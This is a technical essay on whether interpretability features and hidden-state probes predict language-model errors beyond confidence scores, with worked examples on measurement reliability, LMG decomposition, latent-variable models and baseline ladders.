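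One study examined why language models that can solve 44 + 22 often fail when the same problem is in words. For each model, the numeric circuit was the 1% of units with the highest attributions on numeric problems. The feature X, called circuit loading, is the sum of the attributions to these units when the model reads a problem in words. Most of the 13 models were more likely to solve problems with higher loading.

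For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors of correctness. Two were confidence scores, namely the average log-probability of the answer and the entropy of the next token. The others were probes trained on numeric problems. They fitted a linear regression with all five and divided its R² (the share of variance it explains) by a method called LMG. LMG adds the predictors in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R², which is the same rule as for Shapley values. For only C and X, the share of X is

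$$\text{share}_X = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[R^2_X + \left(R^2_{CX} - R^2_C\right)\right]$$

The first term is what X explains alone, and the second is what it adds to C. X therefore gets credit for information it shares with confidence, as the worked example shows:

| Share of variance in errors | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by C alone | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Explained by the flag alone | 4.4% | 14.1% |
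| Explained by both | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Credited to the flag by LMG | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Added by the flag to C | 0% | 4.2% |

In case A, LMG assigns the flag about a sixth of the explained variance, even though the flag adds nothing. A positive LMG share is therefore not evidence that a variable adds information.

In the LMG decomposition, circuit loading accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness on English problems and entropy for 11.9%. Entropy's share was much larger than loading's in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). The regression coefficients are better evidence that loading adds predictive information. With all four other predictors included, the coefficient for loading was positive in each language, with p-values below 0.0001 in English, 0.002 in Spanish and 0.006 in Italian.

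These p-values depend on a regression that is linear in both confidence scores, so nonlinear effects of confidence could account for some of the result. Difficulty could too, because the problems varied in number of digits, number of terms and whether they required carrying, and the regression included none of these. De Varda and colleagues built the problems and balanced them on all three properties, so they could add these properties to the baseline without collecting new data.

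## How the choice and noise of the confidence score change the answer

Stratification, matching and nested comparisons all hold the observed confidence score fixed. If that score is a noisy measure of the model's underlying confidence, predictions with equal scores still differ in underlying confidence, and X can predict errors by correlating with those differences. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it is supposed to measure rather than from noise.

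### What a noisy score leaves behind

Suppose a latent confidence T, which nobody observes, has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness. C measures T with reliability 0.8, and X measures it with reliability 0.6. Their noise is independent, and X has no other link to correctness. The three observable correlations are then:

- X with correctness: 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.387
- C with correctness: 0.5 × √0.8 = 0.447
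- X with C: √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.693

The partial correlation of X with correctness, controlling for C, is

$$\frac{0.387 - 0.693 \times 0.447}{\sqrt{(1-0.48)(1-0.20)}} = 0.12$$

With 1,000 predictions, the expected z value is about 3.8, so a researcher would almost always conclude that X adds something. The result depends strongly on the reliability of C:

| Reliability of C | Partial correlation of X | z with 1,000 predictions | z with 10,000 predictions |
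|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 | 6.7 | 21.3 |

More data only make the inference more certain. A spline for C does not help either, because no function of C can recover the missing part of T.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a partial correlation of 0.33. The false link was significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

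They also simulated two noisy measures of the same quantity, as C and X are here. With 300 examples, a reliability of 0.8 for both measures, and a correlation of 0.5 between the quantity and the outcome, both measures are significant in the same regression more than 65% of the time. A researcher would wrongly conclude that they measure different things. False positives are most common at moderate reliability, usually between 0.3 and 0.7, because a very noisy measure has too little power to reach significance.

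Noise in C biases the regression coefficients because it leaves part of T out of the regression, and the effect of that part is then attributed to X. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves for additive models that when a model omits a variable, the estimated effect of its input includes the omitted variable's average effect given that input. The paper also proves that making the model's output uncorrelated with the omitted variable afterwards does not generally remove this bias.

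### Two readings of the same gain

The null hypothesis from the first section refers to the observed C, so it is false in this example, and the tests correctly reject it. X helps someone who has only C, because X is a second measurement of T and combining it with C averages out some of the noise.

Suppose that half of the predictions are wrong, and that all scores are normally distributed among errors and among correct predictions. The gains are then:

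| What the detector uses | Variance in correctness explained | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 20.0% | 0.760 |
| C and X | 21.2% | 0.768 |
| C and a second measurement as reliable as C | 22.2% | 0.775 |
| T itself | 25.0% | 0.793 |

A team that can deploy only C should count the 0.008 as a real improvement. It should also check whether measuring confidence a second time would take fewer resources than computing the explanation, since the second measurement would help about twice as much in this example.

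The same 0.008 is not evidence that explanations reveal something other than confidence. The null hypothesis for that claim uses T instead of C, and it is exactly true in the example. Westfall and Yarkoni describe this as the difference between a claim about measures and a claim about the constructs behind them. Researchers usually test a claim about measures and then report one about constructs.

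The second claim needs a definition of T. If T means everything inside the model that bears on whether its answer is right, then a successful hidden-state probe measures T by definition, and no result could show that it measures something else. The claim becomes testable if T is defined more narrowly, for example as the share of answers that would agree with the original if the model answered the question an unlimited number of times, or as the average confidence it would state over many wordings of the request.

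### What the common confidence scores cost

Confidence scores differ in what they require as well as in how well they predict errors. The costs here follow from how each score works:

| Confidence score | What a team needs | Extra work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability or entropy | Output probabilities | None |
| Temperature-scaled probability | Logits, and labelled examples to fit the temperature | None |
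| Full logits | Logits, and more labelled examples | None |
| Average token log-probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | A short reply |
| Self-assessment, P(True) | Token probabilities | One more pass through the model |
| Agreement among resamples | Text output only | One full answer per resample |

A classifier's top probability, entropy and temperature-scaled probability are all functions of its logits, so an ideal detector that has all the logits gains nothing from them. Converting logits to probabilities also loses the logits' overall level, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But with 1,000 classes and a few thousand labelled predictions, a detector trained on all the logits may overfit and do worse than one trained on a few summaries.

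Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. It never changes the predicted class, but with more than two classes it can change how predictions rank by confidence. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes and almost nothing for the other eight, while a second has 0.70 for one class and about 0.033 for each of the other nine. At a temperature of 2, their top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.34, so the first image now has the higher confidence. A feature that adds to the ordinary top probability may therefore add nothing to the scaled one, or the other way round, so the baseline should include both.

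A badly calibrated score can still rank errors well, as with the image classifiers in the first section. Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *The Confidence Paradox* that the language model LLaDA-8B had a calibration error of 31.2% on mathematical reasoning, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

### Eight resamples are a noisy measure

Agreement among resamples is the most obviously noisy score, because a new set of samples gives a different number. Suppose the true agreement rates of different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, and drawing only eight samples per question adds sampling variance that averages 1/48. The reliability is therefore 0.8, the value in the worked example. Reaching 0.9 would take 18 samples, and 0.95 would take 38.

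Noise remains even when all eight samples agree. Under the same assumption, a tenth of unanimous answers have a true agreement rate below 77%. Wang's probe could have gained some of its lead among unanimous answers by detecting these cases. Real agreement rates are unlikely to be spread evenly, so the size of this effect is unknown. Drawing another 30 samples for each unanimous answer would measure it.

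### Stated confidence is a different quantity

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that token probabilities and stated confidence overlap little. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and had it choose its confidence from a list of classes. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break after the answer explained 38%.

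They also swapped these activations between questions. Putting the activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Similar interventions at the position that produces the first token of the answer had no such effect. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer separately soon after writing it, instead of basing its confidence on the probabilities that produced the answer.

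This separate evaluation, the stated confidence, had a lower AUROC for correctness (0.71) than the average log-probability (0.75). But the two scores are only weakly correlated, so together they should predict errors better than either alone. If both were normally distributed, the reported AUROCs and correlation would imply a combined AUROC of about 0.79. This estimate is rough because the model chose its stated confidence from a short list of classes. The gain over log-probability would be about 0.04 without any explanation features, which is larger than many of the gains that studies attribute to explanations.

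A probe that reads the activations after the answer may be detecting the same evaluation that the model would give if asked for its confidence. The probe would then appear to add information beyond confidence if the baseline included only log-probability. Adding stated confidence to the baseline would show how much of the gain remains, and requires one short reply per question.

### A lead that depends on the confidence score

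Diffusion language models write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Editor Has Read-Only Access*, tested whether hidden-state probes could distinguish working from failing programs written by these models. They compared only attempts at the same problem, which holds difficulty fixed.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Confidence score | Confidence AUROC | Probe's lead |
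|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B | 0.842 | Masked-forward score | 0.798 | 0.044 |
| DiffuCoder-7B | 0.842 | Negative token entropy | 0.838 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.677 | Average log-probability | 0.703 | −0.026 |

For DiffuCoder, the same probe on the same programs has either a clear lead over confidence or almost none, depending on which confidence score it is compared with. Reporting only the masked-forward score would have made the probe look much more useful. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe does worse than confidence.

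Even the lead of 0.004 may be too high, because Miglani and colleagues chose the probe's layer by its score on the same held-out attempts, which favours the probe. The DiffuCoder comparison also covers only 95 attempts at 19 problems. They found that their bootstrap handled repeated problems incorrectly, so they do not rely on its intervals. They were right to leave open whether the probe adds to the confidence measures, because they scored the two separately instead of combining them.

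### Measuring reliability by repetition

Repeating a measurement is the simplest way to estimate its reliability. A team can draw 16 resamples per question, divide them at random into two sets of eight, and compute the agreement score from each. The correlation between the two scores estimates the reliability of one set. For stated confidence, the team can ask in two different wordings. If one measurement has reliability α, the average of m measurements with independent noise has reliability

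$$\alpha_m = \frac{m\,\alpha}{1+(m-1)\,\alpha}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The average also makes a better baseline than a single measurement.

A useful benchmark for X is the gain from adding the second set of resamples to a detector that already uses the first set. If adding X instead gives no larger gain, noise in the confidence score could explain all of X's contribution.

Repeating a measurement can't detect errors that recur every time. A softmax probability is identical on every run, so its correlation with itself is 1, although it may be a poor guide to how sure the model should be. It is also a mistake to treat two different scores as repeated measurements of the same thing. On Gemma, the correlation between log-probability and stated confidence is only about 0.3. Treating that figure as a reliability would lead to a very large correction for noise, when the two scores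 probably measure different things.

### Correcting for an assumed reliability

With a reliability α<sub>C</sub> for the confidence score, the partial correlation of X with correctness (Y), controlling for T instead of C, is

$$r_{XY\cdot T} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XC}\,r_{YC}/\alpha_C}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XC}^2/\alpha_C)(1-r_{YC}^2/\alpha_C)}}$$

In the worked example, the correct value of 0.8 makes this exactly zero. Other assumptions give other answers:

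| Assumed reliability of C | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.12 |

Assuming too low a reliability makes a useless feature seem to have an effect with the opposite sign. When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of values and reporting where the conclusion changes. In one of their examples, two questionnaires each seemed to measure a distinct form of agreeableness that predicted drug use. The conclusion held only if both had a reliability of at least 0.92, but their estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

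The corrected correlation reaches zero when α<sub>C</sub> equals r<sub>XC</sub>r<sub>YC</sub>/r<sub>XY</sub>. For the flag in case B of the first section, this break-even reliability is 0.56. Case B records confidence only as high or low, and splitting a normally distributed score into groups of 60% and 40% is enough to reduce its squared correlation with the original score to 0.62, only slightly above 0.56. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes random noise, and the error from splitting a score is not random. Still, it is consistent with the first section's warning that the flag might add nothing to the full probability.

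### Latent-variable models

Structural equation modelling (SEM) estimates the reliability and the corrected relationships together. For error detection, T would be an unobserved variable measured by two or more confidence scores, and the test would be whether X predicts errors once T is in the regression. The scores' measurement errors have to be independent, because if answer length distorts all the scores in the same way, SEM will include that distortion in T.

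Westfall and Yarkoni compared ordinary regression with SEM on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Researchers believe that both questionnaires measure the same extraversion, conscientiousness and openness traits. In ordinary regression, both versions of a trait still seemed to predict many behaviours independently, but in SEM this happened for almost none. *Re-assessing the incremental predictive validity of Implicit Association Tests* later applied SEM to ten tests of automatic attitudes and 250 outcomes, because ordinary regression cannot correct for unreliability.

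The correction needs more data. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with a strong confound, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% power took about 200 examples when the control was perfectly reliable, 400 at a reliability of 0.8, and 2,300 at 0.4. Detecting a true partial correlation of 0.1 took 800, 1,600 and probably tens of thousands of examples at the same three reliabilities.

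Gelman (2017), in *Problems with "incremental validity"*, accepted the warning about noisy controls but thought that SEM often makes matters worse by appearing to separate effects that the data cannot separate. He thought researchers may have to give up some of the questions they want to answer. He also objected to the emphasis on false positives because he thinks few effects are exactly zero. Yarkoni replied in the comments that the problem affects estimates as well as tests. In one example from the paper, a true partial correlation of 0.01 produced estimates that averaged 0.22. Yarkoni shared some of Gelman's doubts about SEM. He disliked how researchers commonly use it and agreed that a Bayesian model of the latent variable could do the same job.

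A narrower alternative is to test whether there is an effect without estimating its corrected size. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect Robust to Confounder Classical* (2016) develops tests that keep the right false positive rate when continuous confounders contain random error. Such a test can support the claim that X adds something beyond T, but it can't show how much.

### A ladder of baselines

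Researchers can also report the gain from X over a series of stronger baselines. For a language model, the steps might be:

1. The average log-probability of the answer.
2. Other token statistics, such as entropy and the lowest token probability.
3. Stated confidence and P(True).
4. Agreement among eight resamples, and then among 40.
5. The question's length and difficulty.

A team deciding what to deploy should look at how much explanations add to the confidence scores it can use in practice. A claim that explanations reveal more than confidence depends on the gain over the strongest confidence baselines. If the gain keeps shrinking as the baseline improves, the explanations are probably another noisy measure of what the confidence scores measure.

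Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, shows how slowly false associations can disappear as controls are added. He used a survey of 56,705 Americans to test a deliberately implausible claim, that drinking alcohol leads directly to the use of inhalants such as glue and spray paint. After he controlled for demographic and health variables, all 11 inhalants had a significant association with alcohol. Adding marijuana use to the controls left seven, adding hallucinogens left four, and adding cigarettes left three. Press considers even these almost certainly spurious.

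He then simulated data in which a single hidden trait causes every answer. The false coefficient was roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of measured variables in the regression, including the one under study. Adding variables therefore shrinks the coefficient but never brings it to zero. If the variables have correlations of 0.15 with each other, his formulas give a coefficient of 0.05 after eight controls, which is still nearly three standard errors from zero with 50,000 respondents.

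Press also warns against trusting a gain just because it has stopped shrinking. It may have levelled off at a true effect, or the survey may not have measured the remaining confounder. In error detection, the gain could level off after the second step of a ladder that includes only token probabilities, even though adding stated confidence or a larger set of resamples would have removed the rest of it.
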